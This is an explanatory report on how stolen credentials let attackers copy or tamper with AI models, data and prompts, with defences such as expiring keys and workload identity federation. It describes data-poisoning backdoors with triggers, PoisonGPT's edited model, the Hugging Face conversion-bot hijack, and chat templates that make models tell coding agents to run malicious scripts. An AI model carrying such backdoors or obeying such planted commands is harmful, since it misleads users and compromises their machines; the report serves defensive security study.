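Some keys, such as those for Gemini, let a thief question a model about an uploaded file but not download the file. The thief could ask the model to quote it, which would be a slow and unreliable way to copy a large dataset but might be good enough for a confidential contract.

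*Cached context* is text that a model has already processed and the provider stores temporarily, so that the customer doesn't pay the full price to process it again. Some services give each cache a name, and a thief with the right key can attach a named cache to a new question and ask the model what the cache contains. Other services reuse cached text only when a new request begins with exactly the same words, so a thief who doesn't already know the text gains little.

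An application normally sends its system prompt with every request, so a stolen provider key doesn't reveal the prompt unless someone has logged past requests. Those logs can be the most sensitive item in the table. If Larkfield Mutual logged every request to the model that drafts its replies, the log would contain months of claims letters, with names and medical details, and might include letters Larkfield had since deleted from its main storage.

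Providers can reduce this risk by storing less data. In *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Anthropic now offers a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Under zero data retention, a provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, so a thief can't find old conversations in the provider's storage. Zero data retention doesn't protect logs the customer keeps, and it also removes prompts that can help an investigator work out what a thief did. Sysdig could describe how people used stolen access only because some victims' accounts had recorded the prompts.

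Fine-tuning data is the set of examples a customer uses to adapt an existing model to a particular task. Someone has usually selected, corrected and labelled them, which makes them more useful to a competitor than raw files. Another insurer could use Larkfield's letters and their urgency labels to train its own sorting model without accessing Larkfield's.

### Models a customer can download and models it can only call

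A customer who fine-tunes an open-weights model on rented machines ends up with ordinary files that can be downloaded. When a provider fine-tunes its own closed model for a customer, the weights typically stay on the provider's machines, and the customer receives only a model name to use in requests.

Both kinds exist on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for training and running models. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in 2024, shows that customers could export an ordinary machine learning model to their own storage, but Google had disabled export for a tuned language model.

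Someone who steals a key to a model that can be called but not downloaded can use the model until the owner revokes the key. The thief could also train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation, but this takes many requests and the imitation may be much worse than the original. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying it offers outsiders its most capable models through an API so that the weights "remain controlled".

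The usefulness of a tuned model's files to a thief depends on how the provider made the model. When a customer tuned a language model, Vertex AI stored the result as an *adapter*, a relatively small set of extra weights that changes how the original model behaves. Unit 42 warns that a thief with an adapter could replicate the customer's tuning. This is most plausible when the original model has open weights. An adapter for a closed model can't run without that model's weights, although it might still reveal something about the tuning data.

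### What Lasso's "access" meant

Lasso Security's 2023 search for exposed Hugging Face tokens produced the best-known figures on private models at risk. According to The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure*, the team claimed to have accessed more than 10,000 private models and more than 2,500 datasets. CloudTweaks (2023) reports only that the researchers had "the opportunity" to steal the models, and describes the 2,500 datasets as associated with those models.

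"Opportunity" is the better word. Access meant that the tokens' permissions covered those repositories, and the only documented download is the private Microsoft model.

The larger claim credibly describes what the team could have done, since downloading the other models would probably have required only time and storage. But the figures don't show that anyone copied 10,000 models, or how many were worth copying. A private repository may hold a company's main product, an abandoned experiment or a duplicate of a public model.

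### How a narrow permission opened every deployed model

The tokens Lasso found had permission to read the private models. On Vertex AI, Unit 42 found two ways to copy data and models using a credential that should not have had access to them. Both relied on the identities Google used to run customers' code.

A Vertex AI training job runs under a *service agent*, a service account that Google creates and manages. By default, this agent could read, change and delete files in every storage location in the customer's project, and open every table in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. A user who could start a job could choose the code it ran, and that code had all the agent's permissions. As in the Larkfield example, a data scientist's stolen credential could therefore open data that the data scientist was not allowed to see, but here Google had set the permissions.

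The other flaw affected models that customers had already deployed. Vertex AI ran them under a different Google-managed account, which had only read permission. That was enough to copy files, and the account could read the files of every model deployed from the project. The researchers deployed a model that contained their own code and used it to copy the rest, including other teams' models and adapters for the tuned language models that customers could not export.

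Unit 42 did this in a test project and doesn't report that any criminal used either flaw. Unit 42 suggests that an attack might begin when an employee imports a tampered model from a public repository. Someone with a stolen credential that allowed them to deploy models could have done the same directly. Google fixed both flaws after Unit 42 reported them.

Researchers have since found related problems on the same platform. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) describes insecure default settings in two Vertex AI services, one for running AI agents and one for spreading computing work across machines. The settings let users with few permissions take over service agents with privileges across the whole project. Unit 42 also reported in 2026 that an attacker could use an AI agent on Vertex AI to compromise its owner's entire Google Cloud environment.

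After Unit 42's second report, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Google now recommends replacing the default service agent with a customer's own service account that has only the permissions it needs. Unlike Google's 2024 fixes, which changed the platform itself, this recommendation protects only the customers who follow it.

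### Why nobody can recall a copy

When Larkfield revokes a stolen provider key, the thief's next request fails. Revoking a stolen model-hub token prevents further downloads, but any weights the thief has already saved will still run on the thief's own machines without a credential, and the thief can pass them on to others.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the way its parts fit together) and enough computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

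The provider also loses control over how people use the model once someone copies its weights. That person can run the model without the filters, limits and monitoring that apply to requests made with a stolen key, or retrain it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

Stolen data may keep its value, unlike a stolen model, which becomes less valuable as better ones appear. Larkfield could replace any password found in its claims letters, but the policyholders couldn't change their medical histories.

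### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 methods that could help someone steal model weights. These include using an exposed credential, bribing an employee and breaking into a building. RAND divided attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a *security level* (SL) for stopping each group.

| Level | Attacks it should probably stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
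|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | A second factor at login, least privilege, a log of access |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
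| SL5 | Those groups' top-priority operations | Outside help, probably from national security agencies |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important for stolen credentials. A thief who logs in as an employee can do whatever that employee can, so a company that trusts its staff completely has little defence against a stolen staff account. RAND points out that measures against dishonest employees also reduce the risk from outsiders who impersonate them. For example, if two people must approve access to the weights, one stolen login isn't enough to get them.

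The limits on outgoing data at SL4 work because the largest models take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If hardware restricts the connection to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months, which gives the company time to notice. The restriction would help Larkfield much less, because a 300-megabyte model for sorting letters could be sent over the slower connection in 40 minutes.

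RAND's scheme covers only the theft of weights, so a laboratory could meet a high level and still store its customers' files and conversations less securely. RAND also calls its lists of measures a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard. In a later study, RAND applied similar levels to the techniques behind AI progress, which are harder to contain because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's knowledge. A thief who can read a laboratory's internal documents might therefore learn valuable techniques without accessing the weights.

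### How laboratories use the levels now

Leading laboratories use RAND's security levels in their policies for managing severe risks from their models, such as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April update raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND addresses such attackers at SL3, so the "plus" covers an important part of the gap between SL2 and SL3.

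Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for developers whose models could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 on its own, but it does promise to stay in line with the industry recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. For the weapons risk, it plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards.

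Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind and safety would suffer. This argument is strongest when several companies have similar models, since a thief can then target the least secure company. It is weaker for a company whose model is well ahead, because a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere and that company's security therefore matters whatever its competitors do.

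SL5 remains a future goal. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" when explaining the change. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first set of requirements for data centres that aim to reach it.

### Evidence on stolen weights

There appears to be no public case of a thief using stolen credentials to copy a leading laboratory's weights. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a top model leaking irreversibly, and cited the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers when a copy appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early-access customer. Both leaks seem to have begun with people who had received the files legitimately, but they show that nobody can recall weights once they are published.

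An incident in 2026 reportedly did involve stolen credentials. In April, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. According to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, the group reportedly combined a contractor's compromised credentials with guessed web addresses. Anthropic said there was no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the supplier's systems or affected its own core systems. The reports describe people using the model, which doesn't require a copy of its weights.

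The evidence for stolen data is stronger, since the intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials and reached internal datasets.

The lack of a public case involving weights is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A laboratory might not notice that its weights had been copied, or might decide not to announce it. People would soon notice if a thief posted a leading model online, as happened with Meta's, but a government or competitor could run a stolen copy privately for years.

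## Changing training data, weights and live models with valid write access

Copying a model harms its owner, and changing it can also harm the people who rely on its answers. An attacker with a valid write credential may not need to break into anything else to make the change.

### Where a write permission can change a model

At least eight parts of a typical system affect what a model does. Someone with write access to any of them can change the model's behaviour, though not always straight away.

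| What the thief changes | Who uses it | When the change takes effect | Usual trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The next training job | At the next training run | A new file date, and a log entry if the owner records changes to stored files |
| Training code and settings | The next training job | At the next training run | A commit, or the settings saved with the job |
| Checkpoint | A job that resumes from it | When training resumes | The same as for a dataset |
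| Registry entry | The deployment program | Within minutes, or when staff next deploy a model | The new status and the identity that set it |
| Model-hub repository | Anyone who downloads the model | At each user's next download | A commit under the account's name |
| Production endpoint | Everyone who sends it requests | When the update finishes | An entry in the cloud account's activity log |
| System prompt | Everyone who uses the application | At the next request, or at the application's next release | A new prompt version, a commit or a log entry |
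| Filter settings | Everyone who uses the application | Usually at the next request | An entry in the activity log |

A change to the data, the training code or a checkpoint does nothing until someone trains the model again. At Larkfield Mutual that might be weeks later. The company may have revoked the stolen credential by then, which prevents further changes but doesn't undo earlier ones. Checkpoints are easy to overlook because they seem like temporary files. A job that stops halfway usually resumes from the latest checkpoint without checking that it matches the one it saved.

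According to AWS's *Update deployment information (Studio)*, approving a model version in the SageMaker registry deploys it automatically only if the customer has a rule that starts deployment, such as the one in SageMaker's project templates. Without such a rule, approval has no effect until a staff member acts on it.

Someone with write access can change prompts and filters without training a model. A researcher from the security company XM Cyber writes in The Hacker News (2026) that Bedrock customers can keep prompts in a central store that many applications share. Someone who can edit a prompt there can alter all of those applications at once. The edit requires no software release, so a tool that watches for releases won't raise an alarm. An application set to use a fixed version of the prompt should keep the old text until someone changes the version number.

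XM Cyber found that other write permissions on Bedrock would let an intruder weaken or delete guardrails, rewrite an agent's instructions, or replace the program an agent runs when it uses a tool. An intruder could also change the workflow that links a model to other systems, so that requests skip an authorisation check. XM Cyber presents these as validated attack routes and doesn't report any criminal use of them.

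Logs record most such changes under the credential owner's name, so an intruder's edit to a dataset can look like a data engineer's routine work. Deletions stand out more. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a set of ready-made alerts for Bedrock, includes one for the deletion of a guardrail and another for the deletion of the settings that record prompts and answers. Both use CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity. An intruder who only made a filter more permissive would not set off either alert.

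### Why "latest" spreads a change

A *floating reference* is a name, such as "latest" or "main", that the owner of a repository can point at a new version at any time. A program that uses one receives whichever version the name points to at the time of the request. A fixed reference identifies a single version, often by a *commit hash*, a string calculated from that version's contents.

Floating references are the default on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the software fetches the latest version on the main branch unless the developer names another. CRAN's *Package {hfhub}* (2026), the manual for a tool that downloads Hugging Face files in the programming language R, describes the same default. A developer who copies the shortest working example will therefore accept the next version from anyone with the owner's write token, perhaps without realising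 it.

Suppose Larkfield's research partner runs the shared model on servers that download it when they start. A thief with Larkfield's write token replaces the weights on Tuesday. Servers that started on Monday still have the old weights in memory. On Wednesday the partner needs more capacity and starts two new servers, which load the altered weights. The same letter can now get a different answer depending on which server handles it, even though the partner's staff haven't changed the model.

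The partner could work out afterwards what each server had loaded. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the software keeps a local record of the commit that each branch name last pointed to, and stores each commit's files separately. However, companies often delete temporary cloud machines once demand falls, and this record is deleted with them.

Malicious models discovered in November 2026 show how a later update can make an earlier download dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five such models. Two of them contained a Windows program that gives a stranger remote control of a computer, hidden after the weights, where the software that runs models never reads.

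On 26 November the account holder updated the two models' *chat template*, a small script that prepares each prompt. The models then began every reply with a command to unpack and run the hidden program. People who had downloaded them before that date had the program but not the command. By 27 November the two models had 1,946 downloads between them, a count that doesn't separate downloads before and after the update. The publisher was using its own account, but a thief with a write token for a well-known model could update it in the same way and reach far more people.

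Floating references remain common because they also deliver fixes automatically. A user who pins a version is protected from a malicious update but has to notice and install every fix manually.

### One altered file at Larkfield

Suppose a thief uses the cloud access key of Larkfield's data engineer to relabel a few hundred claims letters, so that letters mentioning one repair firm count as urgent. The firm would gain because Larkfield would handle its invoices first.

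| Day | What happens | What Larkfield or its partner could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thief overwrites the file of labelled letters | One change under the data engineer's name |
| 3 | Larkfield revokes the key after an unrelated alert | Nothing that points to the file |
| 10 | The scheduled training job reads the letters and saves new weights | A normal training run |
| 11 | The data scientist tests the new version | Normal accuracy |
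| 12 | The manager approves it and the deployment program puts it into service | A normal approval |
| 13 | An employee uploads a copy to Hugging Face | A normal commit |
| 14 | The partner's server downloads "main" | A new commit hash |

The test on day 11 misses the problem because the test letters come from the same file and carry the same false labels. The model's predictions match those labels, so its score stays high. A separate set of letters, labelled by other people and stored where the data engineer's key gave no access, might reveal the problem, but only if it included enough letters about that repair firm.

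Repairing the dataset corrects only the next training run. Larkfield also has to replace the model at the endpoint, the weights in storage and the copy on Hugging Face, and persuade its partner to download the model again. If another team has built its own model from the altered weights, some of the false preference may persist in that model.

If the thief had altered the weights after day 11, the altered weights would not have been tested. A registry that records where a file is stored but nothing about its contents would still show the version as tested and approved.

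### Files that run code when loaded

Larkfield's altered labels change what the model does without putting a harmful program on anyone's computer. Tampering can also produce a file that attacks the machine that loads it, while the model itself may work perfectly. The fake Llama model that stole credentials is an example, though it had no weights.

Some weight files can themselves contain such code. Many PyTorch models use Pickle, a general format for saving Python data, which can include instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. The victim is whoever loads the file, and the intruder gains the permissions of the program that loaded it.

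A scanner can look for suspicious instructions in a Pickle file, but altered weights are still just numbers, so they contain no instructions to find. Hugging Face created Safetensors, a format that stores the weights without any code, to prevent model files from running malicious code on the machine that loads them. The format doesn't affect how the weights make the model behave, so a model altered to favor one repair firm could still be saved as a Safetensors file.

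The models malspark found don't fit neatly into either category. Their chat templates altered the model's output, which was dangerous because a person or an agent might then run it. Three of the five targeted AI coding agents with command-line access and contained instructions to download and run a script whenever the user typed a common phrase.

### Hugging Face's conversion bot

A Hugging Face service meant to replace Pickle files could be used to tamper with models. It converted PyTorch models into Safetensors files. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including someone else's. The service loaded the old file, saved it in the new format and sent the owner a *pull request*, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject, from an official Hugging Face bot.

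In early 2024, the AI security company HiddenLayer examined Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service, as described in its report *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*. The converter had to load each Pickle file before converting it, so a malicious model could run code on the converter's machine. That machine also held the access token for the service's bot. Anyone who stole the token could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name.

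HiddenLayer developed the attack on its own copy of the converter. It then submitted a malicious model to the live service, which converted it and opened a pull request as usual. The researchers also confirmed that code in the model could contact an outside address, which a thief would need to do to send the token out. They say they didn't take the token. They inferred that it was there from the converter's published code, which read it from an environment variable.

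The team tested a more serious attack on an imitation of the service and found that code from one user's request stayed active when the next request arrived. On the real service, an intruder could have used this to alter other users' models during conversion. Those users would have had little reason to doubt the result, because they had requested the conversion themselves. The intruder could also have stolen the access token of anyone converting a private repository, and with it gained access to every private model and dataset that person could read.

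A stolen bot token would have let an intruder propose changes to repositories, but each owner had to accept them. Many owners trusted the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. Google and Microsoft had both accepted its changes in some of their repositories. For one Google image model, which had been downloaded more than 3.8 million times in the previous month, the bot's pull request was the only one Google had accepted. An owner who wanted to check such a proposal would have needed a program to compare the numbers in two large files, since nobody can judge them by eye.

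HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, to give the company time to shut the service down or add safeguards. HiddenLayer's account doesn't include Hugging Face's response or explain how the company fixed the converter. HiddenLayer asked whether someone might have compromised the service earlier, but had no evidence of this and saw no sign of tampering in the Google model.

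About a year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the Safetensors library, had reported that the conversion tool was vulnerable to malicious code. That flaw endangers one person when a developer runs the tool on their own computer, but it became a risk to the whole site when Hugging Face ran the tool for strangers in an environment that also held a credential trusted by thousands of owners.

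### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* how they had edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to give false information on one subject while performing as well as before on others. When asked who first landed on the Moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, according to the AI Incident Database.

Huynh and Hardouin had no credential for EleutherAI's account, so they published the model under a name with one letter missing, "EleuterAI". The page warned visitors that it wasn't the real organisation, and a careful user could have noticed the spelling. Later that year, Lasso Security found tokens for EleutherAI's account. Someone with one of those tokens could have published the model under the real name.

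### The 250-document experiment

An attacker needs write access to finished weights to edit them, but needs only access to the text to poison training data. Researchers long assumed that poisoning would become harder as models grew, because an attacker would have to control the same share of a larger dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

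The researchers tried to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the *trigger*. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (model weight). For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models.

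The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Parameters in the model | Training text | Share of the text in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
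| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The team measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged, and in the poisoned models the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 155,000 documents of the average length used here.

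Someone with stolen write access to a dataset could replace far more than 250 documents, but the result still matters because a small change is easier to hide. Adding 250 documents to 260 billion tokens of text hardly affects the dataset's size or any average calculated from it, so a company that monitors only those figures would probably miss the change.

Larkfield doesn't train language models from scratch, and a second group of experiments is closer to what ordinary companies do. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

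The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A thief with a provider key that permits fine-tuning could therefore create an altered version of a closed model without access to its weights. But fine-tuning normally produces a new model with its own name. The victim's application would keep using the old one until somebody changed its settings, so the thief would need write access to those settings too.

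The from-scratch experiments have important limits. Gibberish is easy to measure and relatively harmless, and the study doesn't establish whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. Teaching an agent to steal files only under certain conditions would be much harder. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many leading models. The team also didn't have to get its documents past the filters that developers apply to web text, although a thief who can write to the finished dataset could avoid those filters too.

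### Whether the change survives and shows up in tests

After a language model's first long training run, its developer usually trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor to examine part of the question of whether backdoors survive this later training. They taught a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once this worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

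The clean training gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. A backdoor that faded faster at first could end up stronger than one that faded slowly. Because they had only three such comparisons, the researchers didn't try to explain the pattern. A company can't assume from these results that another month of ordinary training will remove a backdoor.

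The study didn't put any poisoned model through the full sequence of later training that a commercial assistant receives. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive such training as inconclusive. One group's results suggested that gibberish backdoors survive two common kinds of later training, but its largest models were trained on relatively little text for their size. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had added the backdoors after initial training rather than during it.

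Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a well-made backdoor. The poisoned Llama model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data, and it still refused most harmful requests that lacked the trigger. It usually refused even when the request contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have to guess it almost exactly. But the first routine test should reveal clumsy tampering that makes a model worse at its main task.

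### Changes to live prompts

A system prompt is much easier to change than a set of weights. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then brought up violence against white South Africans in answers to unrelated questions.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI blamed an unnamed employee and promised extra checks. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, and that it has since published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publishing them lets outsiders notice changes, provided the published prompts are the ones in use.

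In 2026 the security company CodeWall reported write access to the prompts of Lilli, the AI tool that McKinsey's consultants use. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that on 28 February, CodeWall's AI agent found parts of Lilli's system that required no login. The agent then exploited a flaw that let outsiders send their own instructions to the database, which held 95 system prompts as well as chats and files. CodeWall says an attacker could have changed the advice consultants received by rewriting the prompts, without changing any of Lilli's code.

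McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed confidential client information, but its statement doesn't mention the prompts. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall didn't publish the exact requests it used, which limits what outsiders can confirm.

CodeWall's agent used a software flaw rather than a stolen credential. But because Lilli kept its prompts in the same database as its users' chats, a stolen database password with write permission could have had the same effect. A company that thinks of its database as a store of records may not realise that someone with such a password can also change how its AI tool behaves.

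### The record of confirmed tampering

There appears to be no public case of a thief using a stolen credential to alter a model's training data or weights, although many people have had the opportunity. The exposed tokens Lasso found gave write access to hundreds of accounts. Prompt Risk DB describes another test, in which a researcher registered a Hugging Face organisation in a company's name. Employees mistook it for the real one, joined and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change.

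The best-documented sabotage of model training involved someone who already had access. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for having "maliciously interfered" with training (Fortune, 2024). According to ByteDance, the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources and tampered with code to disrupt a research project (South China Morning Post). ByteDance rejected rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars.

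The intern denied the accusation and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive. ByteDance then sued the intern in a Beijing court for a sum that Insurance Journal (2024) describes as unusually large for such a case. ByteDance says the interference happened in June and July 2024, so it may have lasted for weeks. The reported effect was wasted work, and none of these accounts describes a finished model with altered behaviour.

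Thieves have used stolen credentials to tamper with the software around models, as in the malicious LiteLLM releases. People could find and analyse the harmful code in those releases within hours, but altered weights would have contained no such code to examine.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is an especially useful case because the intruder had stolen service credentials and the company investigated in detail. Hugging Face initially reported no evidence of tampering with public models, and its later findings were consistent with that. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company found no unauthorised commit or published package, and no sign that the machines it examined had written to its databases. Dubach warns that these findings are limited, since the intruder may have had write access without using it, and machines that nobody examined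 could hold different evidence.

One reason for the lack of cases may be that most thieves have better uses for a stolen credential. They can sell access to a model the same day, but an altered model earns them money only if they can profit from its wrong answers. Larkfield's repair firm could profit this way, but it would need to know how the insurer sorts its letters. Criminals who only want to run code on other people's machines can publish a malicious model under their own account, as did the publishers of the models that malspark found.

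Poor detection could also explain it. The Grok case came to light because the chatbot changed the subject in public, and the ByteDance case because training jobs went wrong. A backdoor that activates only on a rare phrase produces no such obvious effects. The malspark search of 3.27 million repositories suggests that malicious templates of the kind it looked for are rare, but it didn't test for false preferences or hidden triggers in the weights.

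Lack of motive is probably the better explanation for ordinary criminals, who have shown what they want from stolen AI credentials. It is less convincing for a government or a determined competitor that wants a particular model to fail in a particular situation. Such an intruder would try to make a change that passes the owner's tests, and an owner with no trusted record of the original files would be unlikely to find it.

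## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

A stolen credential helps a thief only if it still works, permits something valuable and can be used from the thief's own machine. The owner can limit all three in advance. The most effective measure is not to store a key at all. Where a program must have one, the owner can make it expire, narrow its permissions, restrict where it works and arrange for leaks to be detected quickly.

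### Programs that store no key

*Workload identity federation* lets a program exchange proof of where it runs for a short-lived credential. Many platforms can already provide this proof for the programs they run. For example, GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, can give each job a signed statement that names its repository, branch and *workflow* (the file of instructions that the job follows).

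Suppose Larkfield Mutual uses such a job to publish its letter-sorting model on Hugging Face. An administrator first lists, in the model's settings, the repository, branch and workflow that may publish it. Each run then goes as follows:

1. The job asks GitHub for a signed identity statement, which soon expires.
2. The job sends the statement to Hugging Face, along with the name of the model repository it wants to change.
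3. Hugging Face checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the administrator's list.
4. If everything matches, Hugging Face returns an access token that can write to that one repository for an hour.

Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced this feature in June, and Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* explains how it works. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* and OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* describe a similar exchange for programs that call a model. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers.

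| Service | What it accepts instead of a stored key | What the temporary credential permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Statements from AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, GitHub, Kubernetes and others | By default, the same as a workspace API key |
| OpenAI | Statements from similar systems, or a certificate | Whatever the chosen service account may do, or less |
| Hugging Face | Statements from automated build systems | Writing to one repository, or reading models that require approval |
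| OpenRouter | Statements from the customer's identity system, on Business and Enterprise plans | Running models or managing the organisation |
| AWS, for Bedrock | An AWS role | Whatever the role permits |

Google's guide to Gemini keys is the exception, since it offers only API keys, which the customer has to store.

Anthropic's customers can set tokens to last between one minute and 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Each identity statement normally works only once, so a thief who finds a used one in a log can't use it again. A program that uses OpenAI's certificate method sends the certificate along with the token, so a thief who copies only the token should not be able to use it.

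Federation removes the stored key, but any code on an authorised machine can still request tokens. According to Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud*, any Google Cloud machine that can reach the metadata service can get an identity statement for its service account. A tampered package on such a machine could do the same and keep renewing its access while it remained there. The owner is still better off, because the intruder has no long-lived key to steal. Once the owner removes the package, the last token expires within minutes or hours.

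The jobs that qualify for tokens also need protection. PyPI, which offers federation to people who publish Python packages, warns that weaknesses in an approved workflow "can be equivalent to credential compromise". If Larkfield's list named only the repository, anyone who could add a branch there might be able to run a job that qualified. Hugging Face therefore recommends naming the branch and workflow too. Hugging Face also lets anyone with the write role on a model repository change the list. A thief who took over such a person's login session could add their own job, which would keep its access after the session ended, though Hugging Face logs the change.

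An old API key can also undo the benefit of federation, because Anthropic's software will use a key left in a machine's environment variables before it uses federation. A customer can therefore finish the set-up and still depend on the old key without noticing. Anthropic also warns that a long-lived cloud credential may be able to produce identity statements, in which case a thief only has to steal that credential.

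### Keys that expire

Some packaged software accepts only an API key and can't use temporary credentials. AWS advises customers to use Bedrock keys only for such software, and to give every other program temporary credentials for a role. It recommends short-term keys over long-term ones unless the software can't work with a key that changes every few hours.

Customers who need no Bedrock keys can set an organisation-wide rule that forbids both creating and using them. The ban on use is essential because the customer's own computer generates short-term keys, which AWS can't block. The ban on creation should name Bedrock, or it will also stop staff from creating credentials for two unrelated AWS services. Customers who do need long-term keys can set a maximum lifetime. AWS also tells them to replace the AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess policy with a narrower one if it permits more than the program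 needs.

Trend Micro's *Check for Long-Term API Keys* rates any long-term Bedrock key as high risk and adds that a short-term key works only in the region where the customer created it. Datadog's *Creation of new AWS Bedrock long term access key* describes an alert for keys created without an expiry date.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* suggests how many leaked keys an age limit would disable. In August 2026 the company retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys, and 88% still worked. Of the 2,903 working keys whose creation dates it could read, half were more than five years old and only 25 were less than 30 days old, so a 30-day limit would have disabled 99% of them. Many of the keys gave access to little, since the median account had spent three cents in the previous month, but 50 accounts had spent more than $1,000.

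Expiry protects less against a thief who acts at once. At the Jet Night rate, a stolen 12-hour key could cost its owner $1.5 million. Expiry can also cause outages. Anthropic emails a key's creator before the key expires, but that person may no longer look after the program that uses it.

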